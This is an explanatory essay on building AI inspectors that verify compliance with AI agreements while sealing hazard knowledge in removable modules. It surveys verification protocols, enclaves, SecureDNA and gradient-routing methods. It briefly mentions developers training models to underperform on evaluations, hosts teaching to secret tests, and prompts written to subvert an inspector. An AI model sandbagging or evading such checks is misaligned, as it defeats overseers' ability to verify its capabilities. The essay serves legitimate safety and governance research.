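# Sealing Dangerous Knowledge Inside an AI Inspector

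## What an AI inspector is and why its knowledge is a problem

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines a developer's or a state's data, models or logs and reports whether they comply with an agreement. The agreement might be a treaty, a contract, or companies' commitments to a regulator. The host is the party under inspection, and it usually has physical possession of the machines. The inspecting side is the party that relies on the inspector's report.

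An agreement on dangerous activities might bar developers from training models on material that helps to make biological weapons, or from letting customers use a model to attack computer networks. To recognise violations, an inspector may need hazard knowledge, which is information or skill that helps to recognise a dangerous activity and could also help to carry it out. One response is to confine that knowledge to a separable part of the inspector, called the hazard module, and prevent both the host and the inspecting side from accessing it. Nobody appears to have built a complete inspector this way. The parts exist in research on machine learning, secure hardware and arms control, but some are much closer to ready than others.

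### Why anyone would send an AI

*AI Verification* (Harack 2026) explains why governments and AI companies gain from proving that they keep their promises, but also have reasons to keep their files private. A company can sell its products more easily if outsiders can confirm that they follow the rules, and credible evidence that a rival is not using civilian AI for military purposes can help a state keep the peace. But states fear that other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear losing the insights that give them a competitive advantage.

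Sending people does not solve this, because a human inspector sees more than the job requires and remembers it afterwards. Harack argues that code can lack any means of storing or transmitting what the job does not require, and that all parties can read it beforehand, byte by byte. This argument is good for a short program but much weaker for the kind of AI that could judge a scientific document. A large language model, which learns from text to predict and produce text, consists of billions of numbers, and no one can tell from reading them what the model will do. An AI inspector therefore has one advantage over a human, because its operators can wipe its memory after each job, but it lacks the transparency that makes ordinary code easy to trust.

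### What the proposals would have an AI do

Scher and Thiergart (2024) gave an early sketch of an AI inspector in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Two countries would jointly design an "Evaluations Bot" and run it in a data centre that both trust. The bot would test each country's models, including with hostile prompts, and release only a result that neither country minds the other seeing. Because both countries helped design it, both could have some confidence that it had no hidden function for leaking secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI work of this general kind was one to four years away. They also warned that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy, and that it would have to withstand prompts written to subvert it.

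A working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, describes the technical design in more detail. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that the host and the inspecting side are hostile states with the best hackers in the world, that the host wants to break the rules undetected, and that the inspecting side wants to steal the host's models, code and training data. Devices on the host's network compute hashes of the traffic (short fingerprints that commit the host to the data without revealing it) and send only those to the inspecting side. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random. The host must feed the matching original data into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility, where "inspector agents" judge whether the work broke a rule. If they find nothing wrong,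 the only output is the list of hashes they checked.

Cankaya would use AI agents for only part of this. An ordinary program can check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a model's outputs amount to help with a forbidden use takes judgement, so the agents would do that. The draft leaves open what criteria they should apply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) has a similar gap, because its protocols for showing that models, data and code are compliant take a suite of evaluations as given. These proposals focus mostly on proving that the right test ran on the right data, and much less on what expertise the test requires.

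*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a working inspector, a prototype for auditing private software. An AI auditor reads the owner's files through an interface that only lets it list, open and search them. It may answer questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tried it on 21 published research codebases, with a second AI agent asking, among other things, whether the code implemented the accompanying paper. A few answers were unexpectedly negative but seemed correct when checked by hand. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, every question about whether they matched got a negative answer. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes.

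This is decent evidence that a language model can make such judgements through a very narrow channel. It provides no evidence about secrecy, because Rowstron only emulated the secure hardware and ran the language model on an outside company's servers, where the more capable models were. The task also didn't require any hazard knowledge.

### Who does the checking now

Human evaluators and auditors currently do this work. Developers generally give them what Harack calls "black box" access, which means they can question a model and read its replies but cannot examine its training data or internals.

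The current arrangement in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control, starting with each company's own monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether those controls work. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no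 deadline to finish. The accord also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

A company can have its auditor sign a confidentiality agreement that a court can enforce. Rival states have no court to enforce such an agreement between them, so they have the strongest case for using an AI inspector.

### The dilemma in one example

Suppose a developer is training a model for biological research. An agreement allows biology in general but excludes a defined category of material that would help someone make a weapon. The training data includes unpublished results from drug companies, which the developer has promised to keep confidential. An AI inspector runs inside the developer's data centre, reads the training data and answers only "within the agreement" or "outside it", without a list of documents, a score or reasons.

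If this inspector knows no dangerous biology, it may pass a document that contains no obvious keywords and is dangerous only because of what an expert could do with it. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which proposes an automated "Inspector" for laws such as the EU AI Act, warns that such a tool will label a non-compliant system compliant if it lacks the facts that show otherwise. An inspector that has all the facts but lacks the expertise to interpret them makes the same error.

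An inspector that retains dangerous knowledge is worth stealing. Someone who copies it gains a tool that can at least tell dangerous biology from harmless biology, and someone who can only question it can try to extract the knowledge through its answers. Harack notes that a test of a model's insight into biological weapons may itself need such knowledge to operate. Scher and Thiergart raise a related problem for countries that agree to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data, because they must first define that knowledge, and the definition may spread it.

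An inspector that knows little might be enough. Scher and Thiergart argue that a classifier watching for violations in the use of a deployed model can miss many of them and still work, because a serious violation takes many queries and catching one is enough. For random checks, Cankaya shows that if a share p of the items breaks the rule, and every check finds a violation where there is one, then n checks catch at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 95%. The formula also applies to training documents if p is multiplied by r, the share of violating documents that the inspector recognises, which gives 1 − (1 − rp)^n. At the same p, an inspector that recognises one in ten violating documents has a 26% chance of catching at least one in 300 checks, and needs 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

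By this formula, an inspector can make up for ignorance with more work, but only if its misses are independent. An inspector that lacks knowledge of a field will miss every document in that field, so r is zero for the whole class and more sampling doesn't help. A host that meant to cheat would look for such a class.

Negotiators could also write a broader rule. Scher and Thiergart note that a ban on all cybersecurity content is easier to enforce than a ban on offensive use. In the biology case, the inspector would need little hazard knowledge to enforce a ban on entire subfields. Such broad bans would also stop the developer from doing some legitimate research. How much the inspector must know therefore depends partly on how precisely the agreement separates banned work from permitted work.

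### Two secrets with different owners

The inspecting side, or whoever built the inspector, owns the hazard knowledge, while the host owns the training data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the sensitivity of the host's data and of the inspecting side's test data among the factors that any regime for checking deployed AI must balance.

The tests would need to be hidden from the host even if their content were harmless. A host that knows what they contain can teach to the test, in Harack's phrase, and follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that trains a model to underperform on specific evaluation tasks.

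Measures that protect one secret tend to endanger the other. If the inspector stays in the developer's data centre, the drug companies' results never leave the building, but the developer also controls the building that holds the hazard module. Harack and colleagues raise this problem for tests that run on the same machines as training, which gives the host a better chance of extracting the test content. A separate facility would reduce that risk, but the training data would have to be moved there, which would slow development.

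Openness causes a similar problem. Before the developer gives the inspector access to its data, it will want to check the inspector for hidden functions that smuggle data out. Harack and colleagues expect both sides to examine the infrastructure of verification, while at least some of the data for judging compliance stays completely secret. The two are hard to separate in a neural network, because the numbers that make up the hazard module are both part of the infrastructure and the secret itself.

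The record of an audit can also help the wrong party. At the end of an audit, Rowstron's auditor writes a full log of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the owner of the files can open it. This is sensible for private software, because the log describes the owner's own code and the owner can produce it in court. In the biology case, the same log would show the developer how the inspector tells dangerous work from harmless work.

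### What the inspector is made of

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It represents each word or fragment of a word as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of transformer layers, named after the design that most current language models use. Each layer has two main parts. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that the list for "it" can take in what "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by one grid of weights, suppresses some of the results, and multiplies what remains by a second grid.

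Each block adds its result to its input list, x, so the output is x + MLP(x). If an engineer sets one block's contribution to zero, x passes through unchanged and the rest of the model still runs, though perhaps less well. A block, or a slice of one, is therefore a natural candidate for a removable part.

Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the loss measures how bad the prediction was. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The training program uses it to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. This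 procedure doesn't assign knowledge to particular parts of the model. A virology textbook produces gradients for weights throughout the model, and what the model learns from it can end up spread through many layers.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a new or narrower purpose. Harack and colleagues note that small changes of this kind take relatively little computing power. A thief who steals an inspector without its hazard module may therefore try to train the missing knowledge back in.

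### Separating, protecting and restricting

In this design, the builders train the inspector so that hazard knowledge collects in a separable set of weights called the hazard module. The rest of the model, called the core, works without that module. One way to do this is gradient routing, in which the label on each piece of data determines which weights may learn from it. The core can then read ordinary biology, and the part that needs guarding is much smaller than the whole inspector.

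The next step is protected execution, which means running the module in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated region of a computer whose contents the operator is not meant to read. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic have tried something similar. They placed a model and a biology dataset in one enclave, which ran only evaluation code that both the institute and Anthropic had approved. The model and dataset were public stand-ins, so the trial tested the procedure without putting a real secret at risk. Harack thinks such hardware is good enough for commercial secrets but would not count on it against a determined United States or China.

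The last element is restricted output, which here means the inspector can give only two answers. A precedent from nuclear inspection is the information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and shows only an agreed simple result. Some restriction is necessary even if the hardware is perfect, because verifying an AI's output may itself expose sensitive data, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) observes. Even a short answer can be unsafe, since evaluators can sometimes reverse-engineer summarised results to recover details of the data or the model, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025).

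A hazard module can be gated, sealed or both. It is gated if its operator can switch it on or off according to who is asking or what is under inspection. It is sealed if it runs where no party can read its weights or its intermediate states, the numbers that pass between its layers. A company that offers a biology feature only to vetted laboratories has gated it, but the company's own engineers can still copy the weights. A module that runs in protected hardware and answers anyone's questions is sealed but not gated. The inspector in the developer's data centre needs a gate so that the module works only on the agreed data during an agreed inspection. It also needs a seal that keeps out the developer, and the inspecting side as well, because the intermediate states carry traces of the drug companies' results.

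## Deciding what hazard knowledge the inspector needs and in what form

Before training a hazard module, the builders of an inspector have to find out whether they need one. A model that has never read about weapons might still recognize documents about them, in which case it would hold little knowledge worth stealing. If it can't, the builders may still be able to supply the missing knowledge as a list, a set of test questions or a collection of documents, without training it into the weights.

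### Whether a model can recognise what it never learned

Nobody appears to have measured this for real hazards. Researchers have trained language models on data with the hazardous text removed, but they tested how well the models answered questions or predicted text, not how well they sorted dangerous documents from harmless ones. The nearest evidence comes from toxic language and from medicine, and the two conflict.

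Models are worse at recognising toxic language when they have seen little of it in training. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the training data made a model worse at both identifying and producing toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead. They trained one-billion-weight models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, raising the forum's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. The models detected toxicity better as the share rose. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, found that a model with almost no exposure to toxic text was the worst at recognising it. Extra training on harmless sentences from Reddit didn't help, so the model needed the toxic ones.

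Lacking medical knowledge hardly hurts a model's ability to recognize medical content, at least on an easy version of the task. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights on data with medical content filtered out. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's intermediate states, to tell medical words from other words. The filtered models did only slightly worse than an unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

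Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model without medical training can recognize medical text because it is unfamiliar. Toxic text doesn't stand out this way, because it puts ordinary words to a nasty use. They tested the idea by asking models to tell neurology from infectious disease, both unfamiliar to a model without medical training. Models that had trained without individual medical words now did much worse than the unfiltered model.

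The inspector in the biology data centre would face something like this harder task. The drug companies' unpublished results and weapons work would both be unfamiliar to it, so if it relied on unfamiliarity, it would flag both. That might be enough to enforce a ban on an entire subfield, but it would not support a rule that separates dangerous virology from harmless virology.

This evidence is thin. Rathi and Radford ran the finer test only on tiny models of 61 million weights, and larger ones may do better. Models trained on data with whole medical documents removed, rather than individual words, did about as well as the unfiltered model. But that cruder filter also removed much less medical knowledge. At the largest size, the document-filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power, while the word-filtered model only matched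 one trained with less than a 7,000th. The document-filtered models may have kept their recognition because they kept some of the knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is the best-known experiment on an actual hazard. They removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions that experts designed to cover topics close to bioweapons while being harmless in themselves. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models also resisted relearning the material when fine-tuned on some 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of related text. Filtering can therefore make a model lastingly ignorant, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether such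 a model would notice a dangerous document.

To make the filter, however, they had to build a detector of dangerous documents. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the training documents. For a second, finer check, they trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples, some labelled by experts. This detector is already a simple inspector of training data. Rathi and Radford's probe also learned from labelled medical words, even when the underlying model had none. Someone therefore has to hold examples of the hazard while building the inspector, even if the finished core contains none of it.

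### A secret list matched under encryption

The simplest kind of hazard knowledge is a list of forbidden items. Companies that make DNA to order need one, because a customer could order the genes of a dangerous virus. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that compares orders with a hazard list while keeping both secret.

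SecureDNA cuts each order into overlapping windows of 30 or 42 DNA bases, and translates the order into protein to get windows of 20 amino acids. The hash of these windows has to depend on a secret key, k, because an ordinary hash would not hide them. There are four bases, so a window of 30 has 4^30 possible values, or about 10^18, and a determined attacker could hash them all and look for matches.

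The key k must stay hidden from the DNA company, and the order must stay hidden from whoever holds k. A standard way to do this is to turn the window into a number h in a suitable mathematical group. The company picks a random number b and sends h^b to the keyholder, who returns h^(bk). The company then undoes b to get h^k, the keyed hash. The keyholder has seen only a random-looking number, and the company has not learned k. The company sends the hash to a database of listed hazards hashed the same way, which returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

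A single keyholder would be an obvious target, so SecureDNA splits the key into shares held by several servers. With five servers and a threshold of three, any three can compute the hash together, and any two shares combined reveal nothing about the key. The servers also replace their shares periodically, so a thief would have to break into three servers between one replacement and the next.

Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on past orders for more than 150,000 genes and shorter fragments, 67 million base pairs in total. It flagged 0.91% of genes and denied 0.41%, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. This is good evidence that the system rarely inconveniences innocent customers, but it doesn't show how many hazards would get through.

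Exact matching finds only what is on the list. SecureDNA catches more by computing variants of some hazards that would probably still work, but a newly engineered virus can pass until someone adds it. The same method would be much weaker on training documents, because there are many ways to describe a laboratory technique and changing one word changes the hash. A hashed list could help an inspector find particular DNA sequences in the training data, but not an essay on how to use them.

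Stolen hashes are of little use without the key. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues report that the SecureDNA team told them the secrecy of the plain list was not very important, since public documents already describe most known hazards. The exceptions are newly discovered hazards and the choice of variants, because someone who knew which variants were on the list could order one that wasn't. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy an important goal, and rightly, since a capable attacker would want the information covered by these exceptions. They also found a flaw that let an attacker evade the limits on how often anyone can query the list. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixes it.

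### Warning signs without the secrets behind them

Some hazard knowledge is too secret to list for others to use. The body that holds it can instead share signs that someone is looking for it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, did this with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the resulting classifier is meant to distinguish a scientist's questions about reactors from a spy's questions about weapons.

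FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how Anthropic and the agency built the classifier. The agency drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators. The developers wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier without using customers' conversations, and the agency checked its judgments. This way, the agency can correct the classifier without explaining the weapons physics behind each correction. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing and has run the classifier on real Claude conversations.

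The test is small compared with the number of documents an inspector might read. Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless and the classifier had cleared every one, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, since a classifier with that rate has a 5% chance of clearing all 300. At that rate, an inspector reading a million harmless documents would wrongly accuse the host about 10,000 times. Artificial prompts may also be easier to judge than questions from someone trying to hide their purpose.

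Unlike a hashed list, a classifier of this kind can catch rewordings. It is likely to miss a route to a weapon if the agency has no indicator for that route, or withheld the indicator because it would reveal too much. Nuclear weapons are also a favourable case, since a few governments hold most of the relevant secrets. In biology, no single agency could compile the indicators from its own files because, as Baum and colleagues point out, research programmes openly publish the genomes of viruses that might cause pandemics.

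A thief who took the indicators would learn what to avoid saying, and perhaps which facts matter most. That knowledge is less valuable than a weapon design, but it could help someone evade the classifier. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other AI companies through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. If it also shared the indicators, more companies could check for nuclear misuse, but thieves would have more places to steal them from.

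### A secret test set

Some agreements limit what a finished model can do, regardless of what went into its training. To check such a limit, the inspecting side can put secret questions to the model and compare its answers with an answer key. *TRUCE* (2024) describes several ways to do this without giving the model to the inspecting side or the questions to the developer. In one, both sides trust a third party to run the test. In another, the developer encrypts the model and the inspecting side encrypts the questions so that only a particular secure enclave can decrypt them.

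The enclave trial with public stand-ins was small. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, it ran GPT-2, a model from 2019, on an Nvidia H100 chip.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind went further and tried the method on real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses. Flash-Lite is small and well behind Google's best model, but the pilot shows that a leading company will accept a test it can't read, on weights it wants to protect.

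A test set detects only the abilities its questions cover, and by definition they don't cover a new hazard. Some answers are also hard to mark. An ordinary program can mark multiple-choice answers, but if the model writes out a laboratory plan, the grader needs the expertise that the test set was meant to replace in order to know whether the plan would work.

Secrecy also makes bad questions harder to catch. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio, which has four choices per question, would score 46%. They could find and remove such questions because WMDP-Bio is public. Only a small group could do this for a secret test.

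What a thief gains from stealing the questions and answers depends on what the examiners ask. If they ask about harmless facts related to dangerous ones, as WMDP-Bio does, a stolen copy mostly helps a developer cheat. If they ask for the dangerous steps themselves, the answer key gives the thief instructions for carrying them out.

### Reference documents for one session

An inspector stripped of hazard knowledge could also be given reference material in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in their prompt, although they had never learned the subject in training.

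This is a weakness of filtering as a safeguard, because anyone who steals a stripped model and has the right papers can use them together. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little, since the thief could read the papers unaided. That is less reassuring when the papers are long and difficult and the thief is a novice.

The same finding is useful for an inspector. The core could be kept free of hazard knowledge between inspections. At the start of a session, the inspecting side would load encrypted reference documents into the enclave, the inspector would compare them with the host's data, and the enclave would then erase the documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a commercial version, in which a provider gives its model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when the model is serving trusted users.

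With this form, once an expert has described a new hazard, the inspecting side can add the description before the next inspection without training anything. The inspector can also catch a document that restates a known method in different words. But a description has to exist, and the inspector has to find it. If the library is too large for the prompt, a search program must choose which documents to load, and it may choose badly when the host's document resembles none of them.

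The open-book test was also much easier than inspection, because each abstract contained the answer to its question. An inspector would have to read about one dangerous experiment and recognise a different one that is dangerous for a similar reason. Nobody appears to have tested whether a filtered model can do that.

Builders who choose this form must also give up circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. When O'Brien and colleagues tried it, it stopped models from using the abstracts. It would therefore make a stolen core safer, but it would also stop the inspector from using its references. The defence still failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

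The documents themselves are the easiest form to misuse, because a thief can read them without computing power or skill with AI. The inspecting side can limit the damage by loading only what a particular inspection requires.

### Expertise learned into weights

Training can give an inspector knowledge that nobody has written down as a list or a rule. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing to build an 800-million-parameter model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module learned from about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion for the core. With a module switched off, the model performed about as badly on that subject as one that had never trained on it.

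In principle this is the best form for catching new hazards, because a model that has learned how a field works may recognise a danger that isn't in any of its training documents. The evidence doesn't yet show this. Roland and colleagues measured how well the modules predicted text in their subjects, but did not test whether they could sort safe documents from dangerous ones. The toxicity experiments suggest that exposure helps recognition, but hateful comments are much easier to judge than virology papers.

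A thief would get more from a module than from a list or a test, because its weights can be copied, run for years and asked questions that no document anticipated. The weights also take up little space. Each of Roland and colleagues' modules has about 49 million, which is under 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The thief would also need the core, since the module works on the core's intermediate states, but the host may already have it.

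The inspector might be able to learn to recognise danger without learning to produce it. Wang and colleagues tried this with toxic text. They trained a model to predict the harmless words that followed toxic ones, but excluded the toxic words themselves from the loss so that it wouldn't learn to predict them. The resulting model recognised toxicity better than one trained normally on the same posts, and generated less of it.

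This solves most of the problem for insults, because the harm lies in the output, but for weapons the harm lies in the knowledge. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models in the same way on documents about invented entities, and the models could answer questions about those entities while avoiding their names. A model that had learned weapons biology this way might refuse to write a protocol but still answer the questions a weapon-maker needs answered.

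Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, set at most about one in 100,000 weights to zero in finished models. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under attack, and could still largely detect and explain harm. This combination seems well suited to an inspector, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety systems could have it by design. However, fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the lost ability, which means much of the knowledge was still there. The method also failed to separate factual knowledge from the rest of the model. Such pruning could make an inspector safer to question, but it would do little against a thief who can train the stolen weights.

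### When the inspector needs a hazard module

A hazard module is strictly necessary only for expertise stored in the model's weights. Lists, test sets and reference documents are data, which the inspecting side can encrypt, replace or withhold without changing the model. Warning signs are also data if they are short enough to write into a prompt. But a classifier trained on many secret examples holds the warning signs in its weights and needs the same protection as a module.

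Builders should therefore use the other forms wherever they work. In the biology data centre, a hashed list could catch banned DNA sequences, and reference documents could cover techniques that experts have already described. Builders could use a test set to check the finished model. The reason to build a module is to catch dangerous documents that these methods would miss because they resemble nothing in the inspector's files.

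Researchers could now use harmless stand-ins to measure how many of these documents a module would catch. They would leave one subfield out of both the reference documents and the module's training data. Then they would give the same labelled documents from that subfield to a stripped core alone, the core with references, and the core with its module. If the core caught no more with the module than with the references, the builders would have no reason to accept the risk of someone stealing the module.

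## Training hazard knowledge into removable weights

Ordinary training spreads what a model learns from a virology paper through many of its weights. Builders who want a hazard module must therefore decide in advance which weights may learn from such papers, and make the training program enforce that choice over billions of words. The main methods are based on gradient routing, which dates from 2024. Its inventors wanted to delete dangerous knowledge from a model or withhold it from users with no need for it, whereas an inspector has to keep the knowledge and use it.

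### Masks on the backward pass

The model makes its predictions in the forward pass of each training step. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient, first for each intermediate value and then for each weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) changed only the backward pass. They multiplied the signal travelling back through the model by a number called a mask, which they set according to the text's label.

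Write v for an intermediate value, u for any value the model computes directly from v, and g for the gradient of the loss. The rule is:

g(v) = Σ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over every such u, and α is the mask. If α is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on some path, no signal flows back along it, so the weights behind it learn nothing from that text through that path. The mask does not change the forward pass, so the whole model contributes to the prediction even when only a small region can learn from the text.

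To remove a subject from a model, Cloud and colleagues add spare units to some layers, train with masks that steer learning about the subject into those units, and then delete them. They first tried this on a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added 64 units to the MLP blocks of the first five layers. On words typical of these stories, the masks weakened or blocked learning in the original units of those layers. For the most distinctive words, the masks were negative, so training pushed the original units to predict them worse. After deleting the new units, they briefly fine-tuned the remaining model on 64 other stories to repair the damage.

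The model got worse at stories about trees. It also got somewhat worse at other stories, and the more data the researchers had routed, the worse it got. In one story it wrote afterwards, the characters are very happy to find a toy "under a big", where the sentence needs the word "tree".

Cloud and colleagues next tested virology, a subject closer to an inspector's work, in a model of 700 million weights. They picked 20 words and fragments, such as "virus", "RNA" and "pathogens", and routed them to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts connected with the WMDP-Bio questions and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the units had become important for almost any text. They then repaired the model by training it on web text, and tried to restore the virology by training on two virology documents. The loss was still 0.18 above its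 original level on the biology texts but only 0.03 above it on web text, which shows that the units had collected some virology along with much else.

A developer who deletes a module can make such a repair once. An inspector that switches its module on and off needs a core that works in both states, and a core repaired with the module off might not work well when the module is on.

### Freezing the core's weights

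Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, moved the mask. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) and some MLP units in every layer for the target subject. It then treats each piece of text according to its label:

| Text | Forward pass | Module's weights learn | Core's weights learn |
|---|---|---|---|
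| Labelled as hazard | Everything active | Yes | No |
| Labelled as ordinary | Module set to zero | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled | Everything active | Yes | Yes |

The second row teaches the core to manage alone. The third is for text that the labelling program is unsure about.

The earlier method masked the gradients of activations, the values that pass between weights, while Selective Gradient Masking masks the gradients of the weights themselves. An MLP block has two grids of weights with hidden values between them. The backward signal reaches the second grid before the hidden values, so blocking it at those values still lets hazard text change the core's share of that grid. It also distorts the signal to every earlier layer, including weights that are supposed to learn. Selective Gradient Masking instead calculates all the gradients normally and sets those for the core's weights to zero just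 before the update, so the module gets its correct gradient and the core doesn't change.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on English Wikipedia, with a model of 254 million weights and 3.7 billion tokens of text. They used the articles that Wikipedia's automatic classifier filed under biology, 3.7% of the text, to train only the module. The module had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. They treated a random 90% of the other articles as unlabelled and the remaining 10% as ordinary.

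For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles, and another without those on medicine, chemistry or the environment either. They then worked out how much less computing power an ordinary model would have needed to predict each kind of article equally well:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology articles left out | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
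| Related articles left out too | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| Selective Gradient Masking, module deleted | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

With its module deleted, the model was about as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with a hundredth of the computing power. On unrelated subjects, Shilov and colleagues estimated the penalty at 5 to 6%. The filtered models did better on those subjects because all their training went to the remaining articles. Results were similar when the target was military history and warfare.

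The loss of medicine and chemistry would be a problem for an inspector whose core is supposed to read ordinary biology. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the labels covered all of biology, and labeling only weapons-related work should reduce it. But a narrower label is harder to apply correctly, and the Wikipedia experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with one.

A worse problem affects only someone who wants to keep the module. With the module still in place, the model was poor at biology, matching an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing power. This is probably because biology articles could change only one attention head and 64 MLP units per layer, which is very little capacity for a whole science.

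Shilov and colleagues also tried a version with a bigger module, with 256 MLP units per layer, and looser masks. The looser masks let all text change the second grid of each MLP block and the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. The shortfall in biology fell from 85% to 30% with the module on, and was 88% with it off. The module became far more useful, but the core kept more biology. Because both changes were made at once, it isn't clear how much each contributed. If the bigger module accounts for most of the improvement, an inspector could have a capable module without the looser masks.

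### Small modules beside a large core

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, is the method behind the modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp that Roland and colleagues built. It leaves the attention blocks alone and adds one small MLP per subject beside the main MLP in every layer. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

h_out = Σ m_i · E_i(h_in)

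Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the layer, and h_out is the list leaving it. E_1 is the core's MLP, and E_2 to E_N are the modules. Each m_i is a switch set to 0 or 1, and m_1 is always 1. With only the virology module on, h_out is the core's output plus the virology module's output. Setting a module's switch to 0 ablates it.

Each training step uses a batch of texts, and the training rule depends on the kind of batch. For a batch from a special subject, the core and that subject's module are both on. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core's weights, which include the attention blocks and embeddings, only with probability p_as. Hazard text never changes the core directly at p_as = 0 and changes it every time at p_as = 1.

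On a batch of general text, the core is on and always learns. With probability p_cr, the program also switches on one random module, which learns too. This trains the core to work whether or not a module is adding its output. A third setting, p_af, determines how often the program draws from each special subject. When it is raised, the model trains on more virology and equally less general text, so the total training compute stays the same.

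Roland and colleagues also give the core and each module a separate optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into changes in weights. Common optimizers use a running average of past gradients, so they can keep changing a weight whose current gradient is zero. A separate optimizer can be skipped for any batch that its weights aren't meant to learn from.

### Reading the compute ratio

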